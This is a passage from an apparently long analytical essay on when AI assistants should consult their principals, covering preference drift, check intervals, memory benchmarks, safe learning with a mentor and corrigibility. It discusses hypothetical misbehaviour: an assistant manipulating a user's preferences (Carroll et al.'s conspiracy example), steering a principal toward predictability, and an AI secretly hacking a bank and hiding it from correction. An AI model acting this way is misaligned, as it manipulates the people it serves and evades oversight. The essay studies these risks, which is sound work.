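Most of the results so far assume that the principal's answers stay true. But people's preferences can change when they change jobs, have children or get bored. Someone who has wanted the aisle seat for three years may start to prefer the window, and an assistant that is certain they want the aisle will keep booking it without asking.

### Drift, context and self-discovery

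An old answer can turn out wrong for several reasons, which require different amounts of asking. The most obvious is preference drift, a change over time in what the principal wants. The assistant learned the old preference correctly, but the principal no longer holds it. Earlier learning doesn't prevent this error, so the assistant needs new information after every change.

A preference that depends on context can look as if it has drifted. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, give the example of Kate, whose assistant learns that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and she prefers tea when she is sleepy. Her tastes haven't changed, but the assistant had learned only part of her preference. If it replaces "Coke" with "tea" in its notes, it will be wrong again when she isn't sleepy. It may then decide that her tastes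 change constantly and ask far too often. If it instead records that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, it need not ask about this again.

Assistants also apply preferences where they don't belong. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or thrift, and then set them professional tasks where the trait was irrelevant. The notes raised the rate of degraded settings in the agents' actions to 38–83%, compared with 5–12% for neutral notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes how an agent can gradually come to treat a preference for fast checkout as permission to buy things without confirmation. The agent then asks less because it applies an old preference too broadly, without having learned anything new about what the user wants.

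The principal may also still be finding out what they like. In the model that Chan and colleagues study, a human suggests one of several options in each round, and a robot decides which option the human gets. The human then learns how good that option was, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

If the principal already knows the best option and only occasionally suggests another by mistake, the assistant can always pick the option suggested most often, and its expected total loss will stay finite however long they continue. The same rule can fail badly when the principal is still learning which option is best. Suppose she has a decent regular hotel, tries a better one and happens to get a noisy room. She goes back to the regular hotel, and an assistant that books her most frequent choice keeps booking it. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can get stuck this way, with losses that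 continue at a steady rate forever.

The robot can avoid lock-in by occasionally giving the human each of the other options, at a rate that falls towards zero. In one version of the game, the robot could choose for the human or let the human choose. The best robot first made the human sample the options, then watched what the human picked, and finally chose for the human. A robot that assumed the human already knew their preferences skipped the sampling.

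This affects the best time for an assistant to ask. On her first day in a new city, the principal can only guess which hotel she will like, so a question is worth more after she has tried a few. The need for experiments also never quite ends. Total loss must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, even for a learner that sees every result, and the assistant sees less than that. But logarithmic growth is very slow, so the experiments can become very rare.

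### How often to check an old answer

When a principal's preferences really change, an assistant can guard against acting on outdated ones by asking again from time to time. How often it should ask depends on the chance per day that a preference changes (h), the minutes the principal loses each day the assistant acts on an outdated preference (L), and the minutes a check takes (c). For now, we assume that the principal never points out the mistake.

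If the assistant checks every T days, the checks take c/T minutes a day. A change comes on average halfway between two checks, so the assistant acts on the old preference for T/2 days. Changes come at rate h, so outdated preferences lose the principal h × L × T/2 minutes a day. The total is:

c/T + hLT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

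T = √(2c/(hL))

This approximation works when a preference rarely changes twice between checks. The table assumes that a check takes one minute and that the preference changes once every 200 days on average.

| Loss per day from an outdated preference | Best interval | Checks per year | Total minutes lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 40 days | 9 | 18 |
| 1 minute | 20 days | 18 | 37 |
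| 4 minutes | 10 days | 37 | 73 |
| 16 minutes | 5 days | 73 | 146 |

Quadrupling the stakes doubles the number of checks. The length of the relationship does not appear in the formula, so an assistant in its tenth year should check as often as one in its first. Each answer removes the assistant's doubt, which then builds up again at the same speed. With 50 preferences in the 4-minute row, the assistant would have to ask five questions a day indefinitely.

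Most of these questions would seem pointless to the principal, because when the assistant asks every ten days, about 19 answers in 20 show no change. Without the questions, though, the assistant would eventually be wrong almost all the time, and the principal would lose 4 minutes a day, compared with 0.2 minutes for the questions and the remaining mistakes together.

A defender of front-loading can reply that an assistant also learns h. If a preference has not changed in t days, a reasonable estimate of h is about 1/t, by reasoning similar to Laplace's rule. With 4 minutes a day at stake, the best interval between checks would be about two weeks after one year and six weeks after ten. So checks become less frequent for a principal whose tastes never change, but slowly, because the rate of checks halves only when the time without a change quadruples. For a principal whose tastes change at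 a constant rate, the estimate settles at the true h and the checks continue at a constant rate.

Drift can also make a question not worth asking, because the assistant can't reuse the answer as often. In an example from Wang and colleagues, asking about a seat carries a penalty of 0.15 and the answer adds 0.05 to each task that uses it, so asking is worthwhile if the assistant expects to use the answer more than three times. Now suppose the preference has a 20% chance of changing between one use and the next, and an outdated answer is worth nothing. The answer lasts five uses on average, so the assistant should still ask. If the chance is 50%, the answer lasts only two uses on average, and the assistant should guess instead.

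In Wang and colleagues' tests on 20 tasks, 34.4% of the preferences that were worth asking about and fit within the question budget were worth asking about only because the answers could be reused. Those questions would be the first to become worthless if the principal's preferences changed. A low query rate may therefore mean that the principal's preferences change too fast for answers to be useful.

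### How fast people's preferences change

The figure of one change in 200 days is an assumption, but *HorizonBench* (2026) provides some evidence about the real rate. Li, Paranjape and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again.

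Participants gave their ratings on a seven-point scale, and Li and colleagues counted a change if at least two of the six ratings, but not all of them, shifted by three points or more. That happened after 17.5% of the 470 experiences they could analyse. So each of the six preferences had at least a 6% chance of moving that far in two weeks, or about 1 in 240 per day, which is close to the assumed rate.

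Most preferences probably change more slowly than those measured in the study, because the participants picked preferences they thought the experience might affect, and because people can give different ratings two weeks apart due to mood or carelessness. The study ran for only three months, so it also can't show whether the changes lasted for years.

The same data suggest that checking after events would work better than checking on a schedule. If preferences tend to change together after an event, the assistant can ask one question about the whole group when it learns that the principal has changed jobs or moved house. Going by the survey, about one such question in six would reveal a large change, compared with one in twenty for the ten-day checks. But the assistant has to hear about the event and realise which preferences it might affect.

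### An agent that stopped asking

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when an agent learns a user's preferences and those preferences then change. Their system, PAHF, keeps written notes about each user. It checks them before acting and asks a clarifying question if they don't show what the user wants. If it then makes a mistake, the user corrects it, and it updates its notes.

They compared PAHF with an agent that could ask questions but received no corrections, one that received corrections but couldn't ask, and one with no memory. All four used the language model GPT-4o, and language models also played the users. The test had four phases:

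1. The agent starts with no notes and learns the users' preferences over several passes through the same tasks.
2. It does new tasks for the same users, using only its notes, with no questions or corrections.
3. The first set of tasks returns, but every user now has different preferences. The agent can again learn from questions or corrections, depending on its type.
4. It does new tasks for the changed users, again using only its notes.

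In one domain, a robot described in text fetched and put away objects for 40 users, with 30 tasks per user in each phase. A user who wanted herbal tea when drowsy, to help them rest, might later want an energy drink to stay awake. In the other domain, an agent shopped online for 20 users, with 45 tasks per user in each phase. It chose one of three products or bought nothing, and a product was acceptable only if all its features were. The researchers reshuffled each shopping user's preferences at random, and a simple program, rather than a language model, pointed out the feature that made a purchase wrong.

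The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent got right in the two test phases.

| Agent | Robot, before the change | Robot, after the change | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

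In the robot tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than the agent with no memory after users' preferences changed. Its notes were now wrong but gave no sign of uncertainty, so it rarely asked. In one example, it had noted that a user called Avery preferred herbal tea, and it kept bringing tea after Avery had switched to coffee.

The result held when Liang and colleagues used a different model for the agent, a different model for the simulated user or different memory software. In these tests, the agent that only asked questions scored between 30.4% and 36.2% after the preferences changed, compared with 42.7% to 44.8% with no memory.

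In shopping, the same kind of agent scored 56.0% after the change, about twice the score of the agent with no memory. One likely reason is that it still had gaps in its notes. There were ten kinds of product with three features each, and the agent could ask at most one question per task. It probably kept finding features it knew nothing about, and the answers it got in the third phase reflected the new preferences. If so, the gaps helped it adapt, and an assistant that had worked for someone for years, with fewer gaps, would be more like the robot.

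The size of the robot's failure is a poor guide to ordinary life, because every user's preferences changed at once. If only one note in fifty went out of date, an assistant would still do much better with its notes than without them, but it would be just as unlikely to ask about the outdated note.

### What the proofs cover

Liang and colleagues also prove that agents need both questions and corrections. They call a decision ambiguous if even the best guess the agent could make from what it knows has at least some fixed chance of being wrong.

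The paper's first proposition deals with drift when no decisions are ambiguous. Suppose the right action changes once, at an unknown point in a series of T decisions. An agent that doesn't use corrections can't tell when the change happens. Even if it switches at the time that minimizes its expected mistakes, it makes about T/4 mistakes on average, or 250 in 1,000 decisions. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most one mistake per change.

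However, the proof doesn't count against scheduled checks. Its agent asks only about ambiguous decisions, and the proposition assumes there are none, so the agent never asks. An agent that expected one change at a random time would have good reason to ask by the halfway point, when the change is as likely as not to have happened already. The agent in the robot tasks failed because it treated its notes as permanent. A designer could fix this by making the agent's confidence in its notes fall as they get older.

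The second proposition covers the case where preferences are fixed and a fraction γ of the decisions is ambiguous. If the agent asks no questions, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to γT. If it asks k well-chosen questions about each ambiguous decision, each with m possible answers, the chance of a mistake on that decision falls to at most m^(−k). Two questions with four possible answers each would cut it to 1 in 16 or less.

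The main theorem combines these results. With at most K changes in the user's preferences, the expected number of mistakes is:

O(K + γTm^(−k))

Choosing k to grow with the logarithm of T reduces this to O(K + γ), so the total number of mistakes stays small over any number of decisions if the preferences rarely change.

This limits the number of mistakes but not the number of questions. If 10% of 1,000 decisions are ambiguous and each question has four possible answers, asking five questions about each ambiguous decision reduces the expected number of mistakes on them to about 0.1 in total, but the agent asks 500 questions. The theorem holds γ fixed, so ten times as many decisions would require at least ten times as many questions. In practice, γ may well fall as the agent's notes fill up, as the front-loading view predicts, but the theorem doesn't show this. The theorem also assumes that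 users always answer truthfully and that each correction reveals the right action.

### Corrections instead of questions

In the robot tasks, the agent that learned only from corrections scored 68.3% after the principal's preferences changed, compared with 68.8% for the agent that could also ask questions. In shopping, the gap was only 3.4 points. So an assistant may not need scheduled checks if its principal will say when something has gone wrong.

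In the earlier example with 4 minutes a day at stake, the principal lost 0.2 minutes a day when the assistant checked every ten days, or 40 minutes for each change in the preference. Suppose instead that the assistant never checks, and that the principal notices the mistake after D days and takes a minute to correct it. The principal then loses 4D + 1 minutes for each change, which is only 5 minutes if they notice after one day. Waiting for corrections is better if the principal notices within about ten days.

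Corrections don't stop either, since every change brings a new one, but they are much rarer than checks. With 50 preferences that each change every 200 days, the principal would make about one correction every four days instead of answering five questions a day. This is probably the best case for the front-loading view when preferences drift, because the principal spends only a few minutes a month on changes in taste.

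An assistant that relies on corrections has to make an error before it learns of a change, and some errors can't be undone. The agent that relied on corrections also made many more mistakes at the start, before it knew anything about its users. Corrections also depend on the principal noticing the error, and someone who has come to prefer a different kind of news may never find out what the assistant has been leaving out.

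### Newer models and outdated notes

GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might notice a change without being told. Li and colleagues tested this with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. The users mentioned events in their lives but didn't say how these had changed their preferences. One user preferred Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, and then wanted direct advice. When a question was about a changed preference, one of the four wrong options matched the user's old preference.

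The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. On average, 29.2% of a model's wrong answers matched the outdated preference, and every model was above the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. But the models were only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors had other causes. The whole test was also harder because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversations.

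Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered a smaller set of 200 questions. Given only the relevant conversations, they got 27.0% and 58.0% right. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, and helped more than any of the memory methods tested. A user might say such a sentence when correcting the assistant or replying to a check. Keyword search found the conversation about the event in 18.5% of cases, less often than picking at random, because someone who talks about a new job rarely mentions the preferences it will change.

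*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents that had to act on changing preferences, for example by ordering deliveries or booking travel. Its 56 simulated users had more than 2,000 preferences in total, some of which appeared, disappeared or changed between tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 46% of the tasks on average with the full history and 43% when it kept its own notes. It succeeded in all four attempts on only 27% and 21% of the tasks, respectively. The overall score also counts failures to find or use preferences that hadn't changed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference changes.

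A model may also suspect that a preference is out of date and act on it anyway. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed people 500 conversations in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. In some conversations the user's earlier preference still held, in others it had become doubtful, and in the rest newer evidence had replaced it. The researchers then had eight models write replies to similar conversations.

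| Earlier preference | People's choices that favoured acting on it directly | Models' replies that mainly did so |
|---|---|---|
| Still holds | 90.4% | 83% |
| Doubtful | 8.5% | 59% |
| Replaced | 6.2% | 52% |

When the preference was doubtful, people chose replies that asked for information or checked whether the preference still held 55.4% of the time. Most of their other choices were replies that offered several options. So people want an assistant to consult them again when their preferences become unclear, and they mostly want it to go ahead with the task when nothing has changed.

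The models could usually recognise a suitable reply to a doubtful preference, choosing one 82.4% of the time in a multiple-choice test. But only 36.9% of the replies they wrote themselves took a suitable approach. When the researchers told them which approach to take, the models followed it 95% of the time, so their main difficulty was in deciding to ask. None of the prompts that Dey and colleagues tried fixed this consistently, though targeted training helped. Until such training is common, an assistant may ask much less often than its principal would want.

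### When the assistant changes the preferences

An assistant that checks an old answer with its principal assumes that the new answer should replace it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a case where that is far from clear. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that asked every ten days whether she still wanted to eat healthily would repeatedly give her a chance to abandon a commitment she had asked it to enforce.

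The assistant may also have caused the change. Carroll and colleagues model this with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, which the assistant's actions can alter. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his current preferences, but it also changes those preferences so that each later one scores +100. An assistant that tries to maximise Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each moment, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

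Regular checks wouldn't catch this, because once converted, Bob would honestly say that he wanted more conspiracy theories, and the assistant would record that it was serving him well. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that retraining a system on people's latest preferences can confirm whatever the system has already made them want.

If designers penalise an assistant for every question, they could give it an incentive to make its principal easier to predict. It might keep suggesting the same three restaurants until the principal stopped wanting anything else. It would then rarely ask about dinner, its predictions would be accurate, and the principal would have nothing to correct. Carroll and colleagues don't study assistants' questions, but the incentive follows from their argument if the assistant plans far enough ahead.

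Holding the assistant to the principal's original preferences can trap people in views they would otherwise have outgrown. If a principal started out as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would work to keep them one. An assistant that plans only one step ahead has less incentive to influence people, but it may still choose clickbait, which pleases users at first and disappoints them later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what the assistant should aim for and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or makes the assistant too cautious. One of their own proposals allows the assistant to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. A tutor or a therapy chatbot might change its user a great deal and still meet this standard, but in Bob's case only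 doing nothing meets it.

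## New situations and higher stakes

Even a principal whose preferences never change will sometimes give an assistant work it has not done before. An assistant that has booked two hundred flights may have to handle its first visa application, and it will have learned little from the flights about what could go wrong. It can guess and wait for a correction if the principal can undo a mistake, but a correction would come too late if the assistant had sent the passport to the wrong consulate a week before departure.

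### When a mistake is final

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask for help but can't safely learn by trial and error. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle as well as larger disasters.

The agent faces T cases, one after another. In each case it either picks an action itself or asks a mentor, who plays the part of the principal, what they would do. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which may not be the best one. The payoff in each case is the chance of avoiding catastrophe then, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T cases.

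Small risks add up quickly. An assistant that makes 50 decisions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreparable mistake, has an 84% chance of making at least one such mistake in its first year.

Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's:

regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the query rate to go to zero as the number of decisions grows. Researchers in this field usually ask only that the average loss per decision go to zero, but that standard is too weak when one mistake can be catastrophic. An agent that takes a 1% risk on each of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk on each of 10,000 decisions runs less risk per decision, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 0.005%.

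The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers, and an answer about one case helps with another only if the two are somehow connected. The connection that Plaut and colleagues assume is called local generalization. They treat each case as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each feature. If the agent borrows the mentor's answer from another case, the payoff changes by at most a constant λ times the distance between the two cases:

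|payoff of the mentor's action here − payoff of the borrowed action| ≤ λ × distance

An assistant can reuse an earlier choice in a similar case, even if another would be better, as long as doing so causes little harm. For example, a restaurant that suited six clients will probably suit seven.

### Too many unrelated answers

The paper's first theorem is that if an agent's query rate goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the cases arrive at random and the agent knows λ and all the cases in advance.

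The proof places the cases on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. The agent always chooses between the same two actions. In each section, one is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle and zero at the edges. The agent can't infer from one section which action is safe in another, so it can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

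Suppose there are a million decisions and 10,000 sections, and λ is 1. A wrong action then carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that has asked in only 1,000 sections guesses in the other 9,000 and chooses wrongly about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

If there were only a few sections, the agent could ask once in each. If there were a million, each mistake would be so mild that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore uses a number in between, and builds a more detailed world for each longer series of decisions.

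That limits what the theorem implies about any one principal. In the example, the agent would be safe after asking 10,000 questions, one per section, which is 1% of its decisions. It would need to ask no more even if it kept working in the same world for a thousand times as long. The theorem shows that no method can guarantee a falling query rate in every possible world, because some worlds contain too many unrelated things to ask about. It doesn't show that a particular principal must answer questions forever.

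### When the answers follow a pattern

The second theorem is positive. It adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows, and that this class is learnable in the ordinary sense. Researchers use two numbers to measure this:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can answer in every possible combination. For the rule "take the connecting flight if it saves at least so much", it is 1, because no such rule accepts a smaller saving and rejects a larger one.
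- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the cases can force on the best learner, even if the learner always sees the correct answer afterwards. For the same rule it is infinite, because the adversary can always pick a saving within the range still in doubt.

Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the query rate both go to zero if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the cases are not too concentrated in any small region. They leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when an adversary picks the cases freely.

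Their method combines two safeguards:

1. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and usually draws one at random, favouring those with more weight.
2. On a randomly chosen share of cases, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Before acting on a policy's proposal, it looks through its record of answers for the most similar case in which the mentor chose the same action.
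4. If that case is too different, the agent asks. Otherwise, it acts.

The first two steps limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would have done. The others limit the harm when it does, because an action with a close precedent can't be much worse than the mentor's choice. Suppose a policy would have the assistant accept an invitation to speak at a trade fair. The assistant then looks for the most similar invitation that the principal accepted. Similar invitations that the principal declined, however many there were, would give it no reason to accept without asking.

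Both theorems assume a mentor and local generalization, but they differ in whether an answer in one area carries information about other areas. If a principal applies a few consistent rules to all suppliers, an assistant can learn those rules and will then have few questions about a new supplier. But it may have to ask about every supplier if the principal has a separate history with each of a thousand.

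A learnable policy isn't enough without local generalization. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that this can be impossible even when the policy class has finite VC dimension and the cases are well spread out.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that copies a reckless mentor will be about as reckless. For high-stakes work, Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid the application if they can't find one.

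### Doing the job as well as avoiding disaster

An assistant that avoids every catastrophe may still do its job badly, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn a reward. In their setting, some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent after a failure.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Earlier researchers usually avoided the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or knows enough in advance to stay safe. A mentor who knows which action leads to high reward can solve the problem by answering one question.

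Irreversible mistakes also affect how to measure success. Under the 2025 paper's standard, the agent and the mentor start in the same place and each follows its own path. If an assistant loses its principal's biggest client in the first week, the loss counts against it for as long as the mentor would have kept the client. Some earlier standards judge an agent only by how well it does in the situations it reaches, so the same assistant would do well by them if it served the remaining clients perfectly.

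Plaut and colleagues prove that, by this stricter standard, the agent's average shortfall per decision and its query rate both go to zero. Earlier results covered only a limited number of possible situations, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. The new result allows infinitely many, which is closer to what an assistant faces, since it rarely sees exactly the same situation twice.

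However, the rate of asking can approach zero very slowly. The table shows how often each method asks at random over a million decisions, using settings for which the proofs hold. Questions about unfamiliar cases are additional.

| Features describing each case | Random questions, 2024 method | Random questions, 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of decisions | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

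With ten features, halving the newer method's share would take about four million times as many decisions. A practical assistant could ask far less if it gave up the guarantee, so these figures reflect the difficulty of proving safety more than how often a real assistant should ask.

Each method asks its random questions at a constant rate, set in advance according to how many decisions it expects to make. By the theorems, an agent that expects to make more decisions can ask at a lower rate. If the agent doesn't know how many it will make, it can plan for a small number and start again with a larger one each time it reaches the end, so its rate falls in steps. The total number of questions still rises with the number of decisions. Under the newer method with one feature, an agent that makes ten times as many decisions asks about 5.6 times as many random questions.

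Both methods also require the agent to recognise an unfamiliar case by measuring how far it is from the ones on record. The agent doesn't have to know λ or have a full description of which features matter. In an example from the 2025 paper, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the two spots should be far apart under a good measure.

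An office assistant could easily fail to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. An invoice for $980 from a regular supplier looks much like last month's, even if somebody has changed the bank details. Plaut and colleagues call detecting unfamiliar situations "far from trivial". The results for phone agents in *iPrefBench* are evidence that knowing the principal well doesn't by itself make it easier.

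### Assuming the worst about the unfamiliar

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is cautious in new situations without measuring how similar they are to past ones. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world might work. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%. Then it picks the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.

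Suppose a principal's regular supplier is worth 0.6 under every model. A new supplier is worth 0.9 under a model with 90% probability, but only 0.1 under another with 8% probability. If the agent has to cover 85% of the probability, it considers only the first model and switches to the new supplier. If it has to cover 95%, it considers both models and stays with the regular supplier.

This pessimism discourages experiments, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor choose. To decide when, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If it draws a world where the new supplier is reliable and a mentor who would choose that supplier, the estimate exceeds the worst-case value by 0.3. With a margin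 drawn evenly from 0 to 2, one of the options Cohen and Hutter suggest, the agent then defers 15% of the time.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proves that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and may do better, while its chance of deferring goes to zero. The paper also proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event of a given type unless the mentor has caused one first. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance or even know that it would be bad.

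A personal assistant built this way might not sign a contract or dismiss an employee until its principal had done so first. Its query rate could therefore be low because it had stopped attempting new kinds of tasks, and a principal who wanted to delegate more would have to do each new kind of task first.

The proofs assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including every model that a computer could run, but then the calculations become intractable. They hope that approximations will keep some of the benefits.

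### How many questions higher stakes justify

Under the method that Plaut, Zhu and Russell proposed in 2024, an assistant asks about unfamiliar cases regardless of the stakes. If the work becomes ten times as dangerous, the assistant asks no more often, and the limit on its total risk becomes ten times as high. Under the ask-or-act rule, the stakes do matter, because the assistant asks whenever the chance of error e times the stakes L is greater than the time c that a question takes.

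In the lunch example, the ratio L/c was 20. The table shows what happens when it rises to 200 and 2,000, under two assumptions about how fast the assistant learns. In the first, its chance of error after n agreeing answers is 1/(n + 2), as in the lunch example. In the second, the chance starts at one half and halves with each answer.

| L/c | Questions if error is 1/(n + 2) | Questions if each answer halves the error | If error can't fall below 1% |
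|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 4 | No change |
| 200 | 198 | 7 | Asks every time |
| 2,000 | 1,998 | 10 | Asks every time |

If the assistant learns slowly, multiplying the stakes by ten multiplies the number of questions by about ten. If each answer halves the error, the same increase adds only three questions. Suppose a principal doubles the stakes every year for ten years, starting from a ratio of 20. The slow learner needs about 20,000 answers in total, and the fast one needs 14. Whether rising stakes increase the need to consult faster than learning reduces it therefore depends mostly on how fast the assistant learns.

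Halving is realistic when the principal's choices follow a simple rule and the assistant can choose its questions, as when it is finding out how much a connecting flight must save to be worth taking. Random exceptions, such as occasionally accepting a lunch, lead to the slower rate. Many real preferences probably fall in between.

Higher stakes also tend to come with new kinds of work. A principal who has been happy with the assistant's lunch decisions may ask it to negotiate a lease, and what it learned about lunch won't help much. The chance of error then goes back to near one half. If an error would be 2,000 times as bad as the burden of asking, the first question about the lease is worth about a thousand times that burden.

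One point in favour of front-loading is that c, the time a question takes, often rises with the stakes. Explaining a lease might take 20 minutes instead of one, so if 2,000 minutes are at stake, the ratio of the stakes to c is 100. The slow learner would then ask 98 questions instead of 1,998, but they would still take almost 33 hours of the principal's time, compared with 18 minutes for the questions about lunches.

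### When the error has a floor

At both rates of learning in the table, the error keeps falling. Suppose instead that the assistant can never be more than 99% sure, perhaps because the principal's decisions depend partly on conversations it can't hear. If L is more than 100 times c, e × L is always greater than c, so the assistant should refer every such decision to the principal for as long as it works for them. If asking takes one minute, that means every decision where a mistake would lose more than an hour and 40 minutes.

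High-stakes decisions are the clearest arithmetic case for the recurrence view, but they may produce few questions. If 2% of an assistant's 50 daily decisions are important enough to require consultation, it asks one question a day. If it takes on 2,000 decisions a day and the share stays the same, it asks 40, although its query rate is still 2%.

The lowest error rate the assistant can reach also limits what it can do without asking. If that rate is one in a thousand, the assistant can eventually act alone whenever a mistake would be at most 1,000 times as bad as having to ask. Listening to more of its principal's conversations might lower the rate further without any questions, though the principal may not want the assistant to listen.

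Even if some doubt always remains, the assistant has reason to ask the principal only if the principal knows something the assistant doesn't. If the assistant is unsure whether a supplier will go bankrupt, and the principal has no idea either, asking won't reduce the error. The assistant should look up the supplier's accounts instead.

### Recognising that a decision matters

An assistant can apply the rule only if it has some idea of L. A commenter called zhukeepa raised this problem in a discussion of Christiano's proposals, arguing that an AI about to do something its principal would consider high-impact has to know that it should check first. This requires its sense of what counts as high-impact to match the principal's.

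Christiano disagreed that controlling an AI depends on this. He accepted that an AI might not notice that a decision was morally important, so it wouldn't see the value of asking and could do great harm. But he did not think this meant the AI was resisting correction. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked whether such a failure would at least violate alignment. Christiano said no, because the AI would have made a moral error while still trying to do what its principal wanted.

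In another discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible high-impact actions until they do. Wei Dai asked how it could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew those values. Whether an action is reversible also depends on what people value. Restoring a deleted presentation undoes the harm for someone who needs it next month, but not for someone who was supposed to give it this morning.

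Wei Dai accepted that caution could work if the AI were only slightly unsure about values. It could then avoid any action that would be high-impact and irreversible under any set of values it considered reasonably likely. If it were very unsure, it might have to avoid almost every action.

The ask-or-act rule leads to the same problem. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that a seemingly trivial decision has 10,000 minutes at stake, and a 10% chance that it will decide wrongly. The expected loss from acting without asking is 10 minutes, so it should ask a question that takes one minute. An assistant that is this unsure about every decision should ask about all of them, while one that never considers that a decision might matter more than it seems won't ask about any.

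Christiano replied in part that no AI can know every fact relevant to its principal's values, so nobody can reasonably demand one that never makes an important mistake. A more modest standard would require the AI to weigh sensibly the value of an answer against the trouble of getting it, and the risk of acting against the harm of doing nothing. He hoped that an AI would get better at this, and at noticing ambiguity, as it became more capable.

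Christiano also thought the more obvious failures would be fairly easy to avoid. Wei Dai had imagined an AI that, when told to make money, secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know its user would object. Christiano expected a competent AI to know better, and considered even this mistake small enough that people could correct the AI afterwards. He would see the mistake very differently if the AI hid the break-in to avoid being corrected.

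This is a good answer for decisions that most people would recognise as important. An assistant doesn't need to have studied its principal to know to ask before emptying a bank account. The answer is less convincing for things that matter to one person for reasons nobody else would guess, such as a worn-out chair that belonged to the principal's father. If the assistant gives the chair away, the principal can correct the assistant's beliefs but may never get the chair back. Correctability also offers little protection against the irreparable mistakes that concerned Plaut and colleagues.

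The post *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple examples, an AI can't be reliably open to correction unless it can work out human values, and that this becomes more important as the AI's decisions become more powerful and have longer-term effects. If so, an assistant that takes on bigger decisions has to learn more about its principal just to know when to ask.

An assistant that does not know a chair matters to its principal can still notice that it has never given away furniture before, and ask. Asking about everything unfamiliar would catch many important decisions that the assistant would otherwise miss, but it would also mean asking about every new brand of printer paper. The principal could reduce these questions by naming areas where mistakes matter little, although somebody would still have to notice when an item in one of those areas was an exception.

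### Approval as permission

So far, the principal's answer has been valuable because it gives the assistant information. Some approvals, such as a manager's signature on a contract, also commit the company and show who took responsibility.

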